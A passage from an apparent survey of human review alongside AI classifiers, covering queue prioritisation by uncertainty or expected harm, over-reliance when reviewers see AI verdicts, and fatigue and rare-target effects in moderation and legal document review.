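In Jain and colleagues' fact-checking test, using people's answers where the AI was least confident raised accuracy by 1.6 points, but reviewers who were always right would have raised it by 5.8 points.

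Kivlichan and colleagues used their measures to compare ranking the comments most likely to be toxic first with ranking the most uncertain first. They calculated uncertainty as *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the estimated probability that a comment is toxic, so uncertainty is highest when *p* is 50%. They trained versions of BERT, an early language model, on Wikipedia discussion comments and tested them on other Wikipedia comments and on comments from news sites.

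Ranking comments by uncertainty gave better overall results than ranking them by toxicity at every share of comments reviewed in the tests, from 0.1% to 20%. On the Wikipedia comments, switching to uncertainty raised review efficiency by more than 30 percentage points and helped more than any change of model. The model already classifies most of the highest-scoring toxic comments correctly, so reviewing them changes few decisions. However, when people reviewed a large share of comments, ranking by toxicity became more efficient because it reached many harmless comments that the model had wrongly flagged. This happened at a smaller share on the news sites, where toxic comments were rarer.

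The reviewers in these tests were simulated and always right. This probably favors ranking by uncertainty, since people also tend to do worse on items that are hard for the software to classify. A platform that removes nothing without a moderator's approval would also have reason to send moderators the most clearly toxic comments, as Kivlichan and colleagues acknowledge.

### Ranking by the harm a review prevents

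Accuracy counts an insult that 50 people will see the same as a threat that 50,000 will see. A platform that wants to reduce harm can instead estimate, for each post,

chance that the software is wrong × harm per view if it is × views still to come.

In this example, where all figures including the table's are invented, the software flags 500 posts in a day, 100 of each kind in the table, and reviewers have time for 200. Until a person reviews a post, the software removes it if it is more likely than not to break the rules, and otherwise leaves it up. The harm of a wrongful removal is the loss to each person who would have seen the post.

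| Kind of post | Chance of a violation | Software's decision | Chance it is wrong | Harm per view | Expected views | Expected harm prevented per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insults in small groups | 48% | Leave up | 48% | 2 | 500 | 480 |
| Possible spam | 55% | Remove | 45% | 1 | 400 | 180 |
| War photographs | 65% | Remove | 35% | 1 | 2,000 | 700 |
| Health rumours | 30% | Leave up | 30% | 3 | 4,000 | 3,600 |
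| Possible threats | 20% | Leave up | 20% | 20 | 500 | 2,000 |

Ranking by uncertainty puts insults and possible spam first. If the reviewers make no mistakes, they correct 93 errors and prevent 66,000 units of harm. Ranking by expected harm puts health rumours and possible threats first. The same reviewers correct only 50 errors but prevent 560,000 units of harm, more than eight times as much. No post is in the first 200 of both rankings.

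Review time can also change which posts reviewers should choose. Suppose that a threat takes six minutes to judge, because the reviewer has to read the conversation around it, and every other post takes one. With 200 minutes available, a threat is now worth about 333 units a minute, less than a war photograph or an insult. The reviewers should take the rumours first and then the photographs. Makhijani and colleagues describe a "review value" at Facebook that similarly depends on predicted views, severity and review time. Facebook has to update it while a post waits, because a review can't prevent views that have already happened.

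The harm weights are policy decisions, and the quality of the ranking depends on how accurately views are forecast. Ranking by views also puts abuse in small communities near the back of the queue, even when it badly hurts the person it targets. Platforms can limit this by raising a post's priority the longer it waits. Makhijani and colleagues simulated such a rule for reports that were likely to need urgent attention. Giving more weight to waiting time reduced missed deadlines but slowed decisions on the urgent reports.

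Another option is to reserve some capacity for lower-ranked queues. In a simulation with three groups of queues, Makhijani and colleagues compared a strict ranking with a rule that gave one group 40% of reviews and the other two the remaining 60%. Strict ranking produced more review value when reviewers were scarce, but the split produced more when there were enough reviewers to get beyond the top group.

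### Letting the queue set the threshold

Lykouris and Weng combine the value of a review with the length of the queue. In their model, posts that look alike to the software belong to one type. The software knows a post's type but not how harmful that particular post is, and it makes three decisions:

1. **Classification.** When a post arrives, the software removes it if posts of its type do harm on average, and leaves it up otherwise.
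2. **Admission.** The software decides whether the post should also join the review queue. The first decision stands while the post waits.
3. **Scheduling.** When reviewers are free, the software chooses which waiting post they see. They replace its decision if it was wrong.

Deciding which posts to admit for human review is hard for three reasons. First, the average for a type of post can be wrong for an individual post, and the software initially lacks even those averages. Second, each admitted post delays the review of others. Third, the software gets labels only for posts that people have reviewed, so current admissions determine what it can learn for later decisions.

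If the averages are known, the admission rule is simple. Let *r* be the expected loss in each period from relying on the software's decision, ℓ the number of periods during which people view the post, and *Q* the number of posts of the same type already waiting. The post joins the queue if

β × *r* × ℓ ≥ *Q*.

The left side is the expected loss without a review, multiplied by a constant β. The right side represents the delay the post would cause. Lykouris and Weng set β to 1/√(*K*ℓ<sub>max</sub>), where *K* is the number of types and ℓ<sub>max</sub> is the longest viewing life.

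If there are four types of post, people view each for 400 periods, and every wrong decision costs 1 per period, then β is 1/40. For a type that is harmful half the time, *r* is 0.5 and the left side is 5, so a new post joins the queue if no more than five others of its type are waiting. For a type that is harmful 95% of the time, the software removes the posts and is wrong about 5% of them, so the left side is 0.5 and a new post joins only if no others are waiting. If reviewers go home and the queues fill up, the software stops adding posts without anyone changing a threshold.

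To choose the next post for review, the software multiplies the number of waiting posts of each type by how fast people can review that type, then sends reviewers the oldest post from the type with the highest result. A post's severity affects whether it joins the queue but not directly when someone reviews it. A platform with a few very dangerous posts would probably want a separate queue for them.

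Lykouris and Weng prove a limit on the rule's regret, which is its average loss per period minus that of an ideal plan. The ideal plan knows in advance how many posts will arrive and how many reviewers will be available, and its reviews cause no delay. It may shift review time within windows of *w* periods. Apart from constant factors, the regret is at most

*w*√(*K*ℓ<sub>max</sub>) + *K*.

If the longest viewing life, ℓ<sub>max</sub>, rises from 100 to 10,000 periods, the main term grows tenfold, while the regret from sending everything or nothing to review can grow a hundredfold. Lykouris and Weng show that for a broad class of rules, regret must grow at least as fast as the square root of ℓ<sub>max</sub>.

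Some losses remain, because even the ideal plan leaves some posts without a review. The result can't be used to estimate how many errors a particular platform would avoid, since it leaves out the constants. It is also less informative when reviewers' hours are very uneven, because only a plan with long windows is then a demanding comparison, and the limit rises with *w*. The proof assumes that reviewers are always right and that a post does the same harm in every period of its life. Real posts can gain most of their views in the first few hours, when a delay would do more damage than the model allows for. The supporting tests were simulations.

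*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to a language model that can pass questions to an expert. Its rule extends the cost rule from the previous section by adding the expected cost of delaying later questions to the cost of a review. With the earlier costs of $10 for an error and $0.50 for a review, and no congestion, the expert should see any answer that is less than 95% likely to be right. If the queue is long enough that one more question adds $2.50 in expected delay costs, the threshold falls to 70%.

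In a test on medical exam questions, where the experts were again always right, taking the queue into account made no difference when they finished each review before the next question arrived. When they were slower, taking it into account was essential for keeping losses low.

### Labels only for the posts people see

A classifier that trains only on reviewed posts gets no new information about the posts it never sends to reviewers, such as those with the new slang term in the previous section. Lykouris and Weng show that a sensible-looking rule can have this problem. In their example, half of all text posts and 95% of videos are harmful, but the software starts with no labels for videos. The rule uses the highest loss that the data allow, which usually leads software to explore cases it has little data on. But people view text posts for 96 times as long as videos, so the text queue is always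 longer and goes first. Reviewers almost certainly never see a video. Without labels, the software's estimate of the average harm from videos stays at zero, so it leaves them all up.

Their solution is a second queue that holds one post, which reviewers always take first. A post enters this queue when the labels so far can't show whether its type is harmful on average. This takes little reviewer time because the software stops adding posts of a type once it has enough labels. But the model assumes that the harmfulness of a type never changes. If a harmless phrase becomes a slur after the software has collected its labels, this queue may not return the phrase to reviewers for a very long time, so the random audits described in the previous section are still necessary.

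Saketos and colleagues deliberately underestimate the language model's accuracy until there is enough evidence. If experts have checked three answers at some confidence level and all were right, the average is 100%. A system that relied on this average could stop sending such answers to experts and never discover that the first three were lucky. Over 50,000 rounds, their formula gives a cautious estimate of about 1% after three correct answers out of three, and 88% after 100 out of 100 (calculated here). Experts would therefore have to check many answers at each confidence level, and do so again whenever the model or the policy changed.

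### When to stop reviewing documents

A document review has a fixed collection and usually a recall target, such as finding 80% of the responsive documents. Lawyers work down a ranking of the documents, and each new batch tends to contain fewer responsive ones. Suppose a contract lawyer costs $40 an hour and reads 50 documents an hour. If half of the next 1,000 documents are responsive, each responsive document costs $1.60 to find. If only five are, each costs $160. The recall target determines in advance how far down the ranking the lawyers must read, but the cost depends on who reads which documents.

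Yang, Lewis and Frieder (2021), in *On Minimizing Cost in Legal Document Review Workflows*, compare two ways of organising the work. In a one-phase review, the classifier keeps learning from every document that people read. In a two-phase review, people first label a training set, then the classifier stops learning and reviewers work through its ranking. If reading a document costs *a* in the first phase and *c* in the second, the total cost is

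*a* × documents read for training + *c* × documents read afterwards.

Another training batch of *b* documents is worthwhile only if it shortens the second phase by more than *b* × *a*/*c* documents, where *a* and *c* are the costs of reviewing one document in training and in the second phase. Training sometimes requires senior lawyers, who can cost ten or more times as much per document. At ten times the cost, a batch of 200 has to save the junior reviewers more than 2,000 documents. The first few batches may do so, but later ones improve the classifier less and less. If all reviewers cost the same, they would have to read most of the training documents anyway, so the classifier might as well keep learning from them.

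In one of their simulations, a one-phase review needed 20 batches of 200 documents to reach 80% recall. When each document read for training cost ten times as much as one read later by a junior reviewer, it was cheapest to stop training after nine batches, which cut the total cost by 41%. The figures imply that the junior reviewers then read about 5,600 documents, so people read nearly twice as many documents in total. Across many simulated reviews of news articles and of emails to and from Jeb Bush, a former governor of Florida, two-phase reviews saved an average of 36% to 47% at this price ratio. When all reading cost the same, one-phase reviews were generally better.

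The best point to stop training also depends on the documents. For news about Burma, which was rare but easy to recognize, one training batch was enough in a typical run. Larger collections justify more training because a better ranking saves work on more documents.

Yang and colleagues calculated these costs using the correct labels, so they knew exactly when a review had reached 80% recall. Lawyers have to estimate recall from a random sample, which can cost more than the training. If 1% of documents are responsive, they need to sample about 10,000 documents to find 100 responsive ones, and an estimate of 80% recall based on those 100 still has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way. A language model that needs no training labels removes the cost of training, but lawyers still have to pay for the sample.

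*TAR on Social Media* (2021) adapts the legal workflows and cost model to content moderation. The analogy works best for a fixed set of posts, such as a platform's archive after a rule change. In a live queue, new posts keep arriving and old ones lose their audience, so a moderation team never reaches a stopping point. It must keep choosing whether to use the next hour of review on the posts now waiting or on labels that will improve later decisions.

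## Do reviewers judge better when they see the machine's answer?

A platform or law firm can show a reviewer the item alone, or add the classifier's label, its confidence, its reasoning or the passages it relied on. In the fact-checking test described earlier, people judged the sentences the AI was unsure about without seeing any of its output. Jain and colleagues then gave raters nine kinds of help from the AI. Only one clearly improved their accuracy, and several made them worse on the sentences the AI had got wrong.

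### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Over-reliance means following wrong advice from a machine when one's own judgment would have been right. Under-reliance means rejecting correct advice in favor of one's own wrong answer. Average accuracy doesn't reveal either. Suppose a classifier labels 100 posts and gets 80 right:

| | Reviewer sees only the post | Reviewer also sees the classifier's label |
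|---|---|---|
| Right on the 80 posts the classifier got right | 64 | 76 |
| Right on the 20 posts the classifier got wrong | 12 | 4 |
| Total right | 76 | 80 |

Seeing the classifier's label raises the reviewer's accuracy from 76% to 80%, which only matches the classifier's accuracy on its own. The reviewer also corrects fewer of the classifier's errors, 4 instead of 12. If someone always picked the right answer when either the classifier or the reviewer had it, they would score 92% when the reviewer hadn't seen the label and 84% when the reviewer had.

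Let *a* be the classifier's accuracy on the items that reviewers see. If advice raises reviewers' accuracy by *g* where the classifier is right and lowers it by *l* where the classifier is wrong, their average accuracy changes by

*a* × *g* − (1 − *a*) × *l*.

In the table, that is 0.8 × 15 − 0.2 × 40, or 4 points. When *a* is high, a large loss on the classifier's errors barely affects the average. But deferral policies deliberately send people the items the classifier often gets wrong. In the worked example from the first section, only 31% of the flags were correct, so each point lost on the wrong flags would lower the average more than twice as much as a point gained on the correct ones would raise it.

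Over-reliance is hard to measure because it depends on what the reviewer would have decided without the advice. An evaluator can ask for an answer before showing the advice, or compare people who see the advice with people who don't. Jain and colleagues compared the two groups and counted over-reliance as assisted raters being less accurate than unassisted ones on sentences the AI got wrong. This measures only the net effect, so if a display misled some raters and alerted others to the error, these effects would partly cancel out.

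### Ten conditions for the same uncertain sentences

The AI checker worked in stages. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected quotations as evidence, explained whether the evidence supported each claim, and gave a verdict. Jain and colleagues could show or hide the output of each stage and the confidence score. They divided online workers into ten groups averaging 72 people. One group worked unaided, and the other nine each saw a different display, with warnings that the AI could be wrong.

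The table gives individual raters' accuracy on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or less. The AI was right on 60.5% of them.

| What raters saw | All 280 | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

The 45% is calculated here from the other figures in its row. One caption in the paper gives the unaided average as 69.3%, but the separate results for right and wrong verdicts fit an average of 67.3%.

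Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict were the most accurate where the AI was right. Where it was wrong, they did worse than if they had guessed. The gain and the loss nearly cancelled out, so their average accuracy was not clearly better than that of unaided raters. A verdict with a confidence score but no reasoning also lowered accuracy where the AI was wrong. The AI's confidence was low on all of these sentences, so showing people that the AI is unsure doesn't reliably stop them from following it. The verdict alone produced a smaller drop that could have been due to chance.

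Raters who see the AI's evidence without its verdict can weigh the facts with no conclusion to copy. The evidence may also be sound when the verdict is wrong, because the AI can find the right page and then misread it. Showing search results without the selected quotations made little difference, at 68.7%, so much of the benefit probably came from the AI picking out the relevant passages.

Jain and colleagues also tried a debate display, which showed raters one complete AI output arguing that the sentence was accurate and another arguing that it wasn't. Raters scored 64.9%, which was not clearly different from working unaided. They may have ignored the arguments, since this display had twice as much text as the next longest. The AI also hadn't been trained to argue both sides.

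Paying raters for accuracy didn't eliminate over-reliance on the AI. In a further test, raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their answers right. On the sentences the AI got wrong, the bonus raised unaided raters' accuracy from about 61% to 67%, but raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict still did much worse than unaided raters. Lack of effort therefore doesn't fully explain over-reliance.

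The evidence for over-reliance is stronger than the evidence that quotations help. The drop among raters who saw both reasoning and verdict had a p-value below 0.001, so chance alone would rarely produce one so large. The gain from quoted evidence had a p-value of 0.023. Because nine displays were compared against the same baseline, a strict correction would require a p-value below about 0.006, which the gain does not meet.

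### What changed with practice

Jain and colleagues next opened the evidence display to everyone in the pool, including people from the earlier rounds, to collect enough ratings for majority votes. The majority was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, compared with 71.3% for the unaided majority in the first round. Using these answers for the uncertain sentences raised overall accuracy from 87.7% for the AI alone to 91.3%. Using unaided people's answers raised it to 89.3%.

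That comparison favors the evidence display, because its raters could have practised on the task in earlier rounds. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that practice may have contributed. A later wave allows a fairer comparison, since it tested four conditions at the same time with a more practised pool:

| What practised raters saw | Accuracy of people and AI combined |
|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 90.3% |
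| Search results and quoted evidence | 90.5% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdict | 89.3% |
| The same, plus reasoning, verdict and confidence | 88.9% |

Showing raters evidence now added only 0.2 points. Practice had raised unaided raters' accuracy on the uncertain sentences from 67.3% to 74.1%, which probably accounts for much of the earlier improvement to 91.3%. Showing raters everything the AI had produced lowered their individual accuracy to 70.0%. Sending the uncertain sentences to people gained 2.6 points over the AI alone when raters were unaided, but only 1.2 points when they saw the full display, so the display removed more than half of the benefit.

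Experienced raters can probably find good evidence themselves, but a confident explanation can still mislead them. A display that helps new moderators in a pilot may therefore be useless or harmful a few months later, when they have more experience. Displays also take time to read, and in the test with ten groups, raters were slower with every form of help than without it.

The best display also depends on which items are deferred to reviewers. On sentences where the AI was more confident, some displays that included its verdict worked better than evidence alone, because the verdict was usually right. A trial on a random sample of items could therefore favor a display that worsens reviewers' judgments when their queue contains only uncertain items.

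### Candidate answers and divided tasks

Shi and colleagues tested two designs meant to keep raters from simply accepting the AI's answer. In one, Claude Sonnet offered up to three candidate answers in random order, each with a short rationale, and raters couldn't see the model's top choice or its confidence. In the other, Gemini divided the question into subtasks, suggested answers where its confidence was high, and left the rest to the rater, who could edit everything.

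The table compares committees of three raters with and without this help, on all 3,957 questions.

| Help | Questions the model got wrong | Questions the model got right | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate answers (Sonnet) | 36.7% → 20.6% | up 7.3 points | 62.5% → 61.7% |
| Divided subtasks (Gemini) | 36.2% → 21.8% | up 11.5 points | 62.5% → 64.5% |

Although the changes in the last column are small, the opportunity for people to correct the model fell sharply, from 12.7% to about 7.1% with candidate answers and from 13.2% to about 8.0% with subtasks (calculated here). A perfect chooser would therefore have scored 5 or 6 points lower with the assisted committees than with the unassisted ones, even though the subtasks raised the committees' own average.

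Neither design worked as intended. In one, when the model's preferred candidate was wrong but another on the list was right, few of the raters who chose from the list picked the right answer (11% when judging deceptive messages and 16% when predicting which chatbot reply a user preferred). Hiding the ranking may not help if the model writes a more persuasive rationale for its favorite answer. Those questions may also have misled people and models alike. In the other design, Gemini filled in 96% of the subtasks on cultural knowledge and left none unanswered in 86.5% of those sessions, so raters were mostly checking its work.

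Candidate answers and subtasks each raised committee accuracy by more than 30 points on bias and fairness, where unaided people had been far behind Sonnet. On unsafe robot instructions, where unaided people had been better than the model, accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with candidate answers and to 84.9% with subtasks. Candidate answers also lowered accuracy on factual questions by 26.3 points. Part of that drop probably came from poor advice, because the assistant had no web search on that task, unlike the version of the model that Shi and colleagues tested alone.

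Deferring to people only on selected questions didn't recover the lost corrections. Shi and colleagues combined individual raters with the models by taking the more confident answer. On questions the model got right, this removed most of the gain from assistance, because the rule usually chose the model's answer anyway. On questions the model got wrong, the combined answers were still 7.2 points less accurate when raters were shown candidate answers than when they were unassisted. With subtasks instead of candidate answers, the loss was 1.7 points, which could be due to chance.

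As far as the records show, these comparisons were not randomised. Shi and colleagues ran each condition as a separate study, so the people in them may have differed. For the robot instructions, all the unassisted ratings came from only 11 people, compared with 21 and 43 in the assisted conditions. Questions were also counted as "wrong" if the model missed them when tested alone, though it may have given a particular rater different advice. Still, Jain and colleagues found a similar result. When their raters saw the AI's verdict with its reasoning, they became more accurate where the AI was right and less accurate where it was wrong.

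### Hints for judging toxic messages

Evidence of this kind is scarcer for moderation. Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026), in *COMPLLLM*, trained a language model to point out what an existing recommendation had missed. During training, a feature of the text earned a reward according to

best possible result with the recommendation and the feature − best possible result with the recommendation alone.

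A swear word that had already led someone to label a message toxic would get little credit, while a false conspiracy theory that the same person had overlooked could get more.

In a preregistered experiment, 232 online workers judged whether the chatbot's last reply in a conversation was toxic. They always saw a label from one demographic group of annotators, and the correct answer was the majority view of all the annotators. Each worker judged seven conversations in each of four conditions:

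| Additional help | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.8% |
| Features chosen without regard to the existing label | 48.0% |
| Features chosen to complement the existing label | 60.9% |
| The AI's verdict, toxic or not | 48.2% |

A complementary hint named a feature, such as "promotes violence", with a short excerpt and a one-sentence explanation. As in the fact-checking study, people did better with something they could check themselves. The bare verdict did not help, even though it carried the most useful information of the four, according to Guo and colleagues. Workers seem to have relied on it too little.

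Workers also seem to have relied too little on the annotators' label, which matched the majority view on 84.7% of the dataset. If the conversations in the experiment were typical, a worker who always copied that label would have scored about 85%, far above the 60.9% that workers scored with the best hints. The experiment therefore shows augmentation but not complementarity. The hints also helped some workers much more than others.

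### Arguments for and against a legal category

Users face a similar choice when they report a post as illegal, which the European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to allow. The user has to explain which law the post may break. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 450 people in Germany to make such reports with no AI, with one suggested legal provision and a rationale, or with arguments for and against several provisions. Each person saw a feed with two illegal posts. In the AI conditions, the advice was right for one and deliberately wrong for the other.

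| | One suggestion with a rationale | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| Correct provision when the AI was right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Correct provision when the AI was wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |
| Median time when the AI was right | 204 seconds | 236 seconds |

The two-sided display still gave stronger arguments for the wrong provision, but they didn't persuade most people. The display helped most when the AI's error was plausible, such as suggesting the law on incitement to crime for a post that broke the law on hate speech. Users who saw only one suggestion often accepted such errors, but they noticed errors more often when the suggested law had nothing to do with the post.

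Which display works better depends on how often the AI is right. If we take the percentages at face value, showing arguments for and against produces more correct reports when the AI is right less than about 86% of the time, and showing a single suggestion produces more above that rate. The difference between the two displays when the AI was right could be due to chance, so the true break-even point may be higher. Arguments for and against didn't improve people's written explanations or clearly reduce excessive calls for removal.

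Two-sided arguments worked here but not in the fact-checking debate. Sekwenz and colleagues had people choose among legal categories, where it helps to see why a tempting category doesn't fit. The fact-checkers had to read two long outputs about a single sentence. Neither study used professional moderators, who may need the arguments less because they apply the same rules every day.

### Highlights for video moderators

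An older experiment did involve professionals. *A human-ML collaboration framework for improving video content reviews* (Deodhar, Ma and colleagues, 2022) tested highlights on moderators who reviewed videos at Google. These moderators rarely have time to watch a long video in full, so they can miss a brief violation. The first version of the tool graphed the model's scores along the video's timeline, and moderators could jump to the peaks. The second marked segments with the policy each might break, and moderators could accept or reject each one.

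The graph improved both precision and recall, measured against decisions by more experienced reviewers. It also cut review time by 14% on violating videos longer than 10 minutes and by 20% on those longer than 30. The marked segments improved accuracy further, partly because they covered 18 policies instead of 7, but reviews took 3% longer than with the graph.

The moderators accepted only 35% of the marked segments. The designers had set the model to find as many violations as possible and expected around 40% of its suggestions to be right, so the moderators evidently weren't approving everything. But highlights can still cause over-reliance if moderators watch only the marked segments and so in effect accept the model's classification of the rest as harmless. Deodhar and colleagues warn of such blind spots. A platform could check for them by having some moderators watch a sample of videos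 in full without highlights.

### Judging first and judging blind

A platform can also withhold the machine's answer, or delay it until the reviewer has recorded a decision, which the reviewer may then change. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which delaying the answer reduced over-reliance, and Shi and colleagues propose the delay for future work, but neither group tested it.

Having reviewers judge each item before they see the classifier's label makes over-reliance measurable. If reviewers were initially right about 50 posts that the classifier got wrong, and changed 15 of those answers after seeing its label, they over-relied on it in 30% of the cases where they could have. The same records would show how often a correct label led reviewers to fix a wrong first answer. However, reviewers have to decide twice on each item, and some may stick to their first answer even when the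 label is right.

In a blind second review, the reviewer never sees the classifier's answer, and a more senior specialist settles any disagreement between the two. In the example of 100 posts at the start of this section, the reviewer who saw only the post would disagree with the classifier on 28 posts, of which the classifier had 12 wrong and 16 right. A specialist who judged all 28 correctly would raise accuracy to 92%. The reviewer who saw the label would disagree on only 8 posts, and the specialist would raise accuracy to 84%. Blind review gives the specialist more than three times as many posts to read but catches three times as many errors.

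| Design | Who has tried it in these studies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence without a verdict | Online fact-checkers | Helped at first, but not after practice |
| Arguments for and against | Users reporting illegal posts; online fact-checkers | Helped the first group when the AI was wrong; no clear effect on the second |
| Highlights or hints | Professional video moderators; online workers judging toxicity | More accurate decisions |
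| Judge first, then see advice | Nobody | Untested here |
| Blind review | Online fact-checkers, without a specialist to settle disagreements | Equalled evidence and beat the fullest display after practice |

None of these studies involved lawyers reviewing documents, and only the video experiment used professional moderators. For experienced reviewers working on uncertain items, blind review is the safest starting point. The practised fact-checkers didn't clearly benefit from any of the displays, and a reviewer who never sees the machine's answer can't copy its mistakes. Long videos are an exception because highlights save moderators from searching a whole video for a few seconds of footage.

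A review is hard to keep blind if the queue contains only flagged posts, because reviewers then know that the classifier flagged every one. The platform can hide the score and the policy each post was flagged under, and mix in posts that the classifier didn't flag. In the worked example, adding 960 unflagged posts to the 2,880 flagged ones would make a quarter of the queue unflagged. If the platform chose the added posts at random, they could also serve as the random audit described earlier.

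## How do fatigue and rare violations affect reviewers?

Mixing unflagged posts into a review queue changes how often reviewers see a violation, which can change their decisions even when the policy stays the same. What people tend to call fatigue includes at least four effects: reviewers' attention declines over a session, they miss rare violations, they apply a category more broadly as examples of it become scarce, and earlier posts influence how they judge later ones.

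### Declining attention

Norman Mackworth published the classic experiments on sustained attention in 1948. People watched a pointer move around a dial in regular steps for two hours and had to report the occasional double step. They missed more of these after the first half-hour.

The double step in Mackworth's test was over in a moment, so anyone whose attention lapsed just then missed it. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that in screening work, the image stays in view until the person moves on. A moderator who loses concentration halfway through a post can likewise read it again. Mackworth's result is probably more relevant to video and audio, where a violation may last only a few seconds, but platforms can't use it to determine how long a shift should be.

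### Missing rare targets

In a 2005 visual search study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7% of targets when 50% of searches contained a target and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes three possible reasons people miss rare targets. They may give up the search sooner, demand stronger evidence before calling something a target, or be slower to look at objects that resemble one. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) proposes mind wandering as the main cause, based on a study of 60 people who searched for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of trials. If that is right, the problems of rare targets and wandering attention partly overlap.

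Training doesn't remove the effect. Becker and colleagues cite experiments that also found it in radiologists and airport screeners, and *When experience does not promote expertise* reports that security professionals failed to detect rare fake IDs. All of these people were examining images. Moderators do similar work when they look for a weapon in a crowded photograph, but a lawyer reading an email does not.

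### Widening the category

In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), Levari, Gilbert and colleagues showed 21 students 1,000 dots, one at a time, that ranged from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each one was blue. After 200 dots, the researchers made blue dots rarer for some of the students, who then began to call dots blue that they would earlier have rejected. Students who saw a steady mix didn't change how they judged the dots.

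The same thing happened with judgments closer to moderation. When threatening faces became rare, people began to see neutral faces as threatening. In another experiment, participants acted as a research ethics board and read 240 proposals. Once unethical proposals became rare, they rejected more of the ambiguous ones. In the dot experiments, neither a warning nor payment for consistency prevented the change. When blue dots became more common instead, people called fewer borderline dots blue.

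Levari and colleagues think people judge each item by comparing it with others they have seen recently. A moderator who sees fewer and fewer serious threats might therefore start to remove rude jokes. This extrapolates from laboratory tasks, and a written policy with examples might limit this shift in standards.

When targets became scarce, Wolfe's participants said "yes" too rarely, while Levari's said it too often. Feedback may account for the difference. In *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large group of online volunteers judged images of skin lesions. With feedback, they became more reluctant to report disease when it was rare. Without feedback, that reluctance disappeared, and they were slightly more willing to report rare disease, though not to a statistically significant degree. Moderators who get feedback on only a few of their decisions, through audits and appeals,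 could therefore flag rare violations either too rarely or too often.

### The influence of earlier items

Scholer, Turpin and Sanderson (2011), in *Quantifying Test Collection Quality Based on the Consistency of Relevance Judgements*, searched the TREC collections for pairs of nearly identical documents. Among pairs with at least one document marked relevant, assessors had labeled the two documents differently in 15% to 19% of cases, depending on the collection.

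Assessors judged the documents in inconsistent pairs further apart. In one collection, they judged an average of 32 documents between the members of a consistent pair and 133 between the members of an inconsistent one. The difference went the same way in all five collections and was statistically significant in three. Tiredness alone wouldn't obviously produce this pattern, since an assessor who read two similar documents in quick succession late in the day would be tired for both. The pattern fits better with assessors forgetting their earlier decision or gradually changing their standard. A law firm can avoid some of these contradictions by showing a reviewer near-duplicates together, though a single misunderstanding would then affect the whole group.

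The effect of case order on decisions is easy to exaggerate. In 2011, Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso reported that Israeli parole judges ruled in favor of about 65% of prisoners at the start of a session, almost none by the end, and about 65% again after a food break. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard objected that the order of cases wasn't random, because prisoners without a lawyer, who succeed less often, tended to come last before a break. Glöckner later used simulations to show that some of the drop would appear if judges avoided starting long cases just before a break, because favorable rulings take longer. Danziger and colleagues maintained that the effect persisted after they accounted for legal representation, but its size remains in doubt.

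Review queues aren't in random order either. If a platform ranks posts by expected harm, its reviewers may see different kinds of posts in the morning and the afternoon. A fall in the removal rate over the day may then reflect this difference in posts rather than a change in the reviewers.

### Evidence from people who label text

Roegiest and Cormack (2016), in *Impact of Review-Set Selection on Human Assessment for Text Classification*, tested how the rest of a review set affects the label a document gets. Assessors judged the test documents relevant 54% of the time when the other documents were chosen at random or were ones a classifier was unsure about. They judged the same test documents relevant 42% of the time when the classifier considered the other documents likely to be relevant. The shift is in the same direction as in Levari's reversed experiment, where people became stricter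 once the things they were looking for became common.

This could matter when lawyers work down a ranking in technology-assisted review. They would apply a stricter standard at the start, when responsive documents are plentiful, and a looser one near the end. A borderline email's label would depend partly on when they reached it, and that label would also train the classifier. But Roegiest and Cormack ran their study in a laboratory, and lawyers who know a case well may be more consistent.

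Rarity may cause fewer errors in reading than in visual search. In *Effect of Prevalence on Relevance Assessing Behaviour*, Jethani (2011) gave people sets of documents in which 10%, 50% or 90% were relevant. They made the most mistakes at 90% and the fewest at 50%, though the difference between 10% and 50% was not significant. The study didn't test 1%, where Wolfe found so many misses.

Evidence on how labelling changes over weeks is harder to interpret. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, three students labelled the tone of tweets in seven batches of 500. Their agreement, measured by a version of kappa, fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last. The average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 during training to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last two batches, which the researchers consider a sign of inattentive labelling.

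Runs also occur by chance, though. If the tweets come in random order and *p*<sub>i</sub> is the share that gets label *i*,

average run length = 1 / (1 − Σ *p*<sub>i</sub>²).

The finished dataset was about 42% negative, 43% neutral and 15% positive, which gives an average run of 1.6 identical labels. A batch with 60% neutral, 25% negative and 15% positive tweets would give an average of 1.8 even if everyone was paying attention. The longer runs are therefore weak evidence of inattention unless the mix of tweets stayed the same.

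Timing was more strongly related to agreement. Kappa was 0.98 for tweets that all three students labelled within a minute of each other and 0.65 for those they labelled more than a day apart. The students spread their work over more days in later batches, which overlapped with tests and deadlines. Fatigue, scheduling and a gradual change of standard could all have contributed to the lower agreement. The study measured agreement, so it doesn't show how much accuracy fell.

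*Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) describes a system that assigns labelling work partly according to how tired annotators are likely to be. Its designers found no figures for the effect of fatigue on specific tasks in the sources they reviewed, so they assumed that annotators might begin to tire after 50 labels.

### How a classifier changes the reviewer's work

Filtering the queue with a classifier makes violations more common in it. In the first section's worked example, their share rose from 1% to 31%. Reviewers of the flagged posts get more practice at finding violations, so they should be less likely to overlook one. They may also become stricter about what counts as a violation, as Roegiest and Cormack's assessors did.

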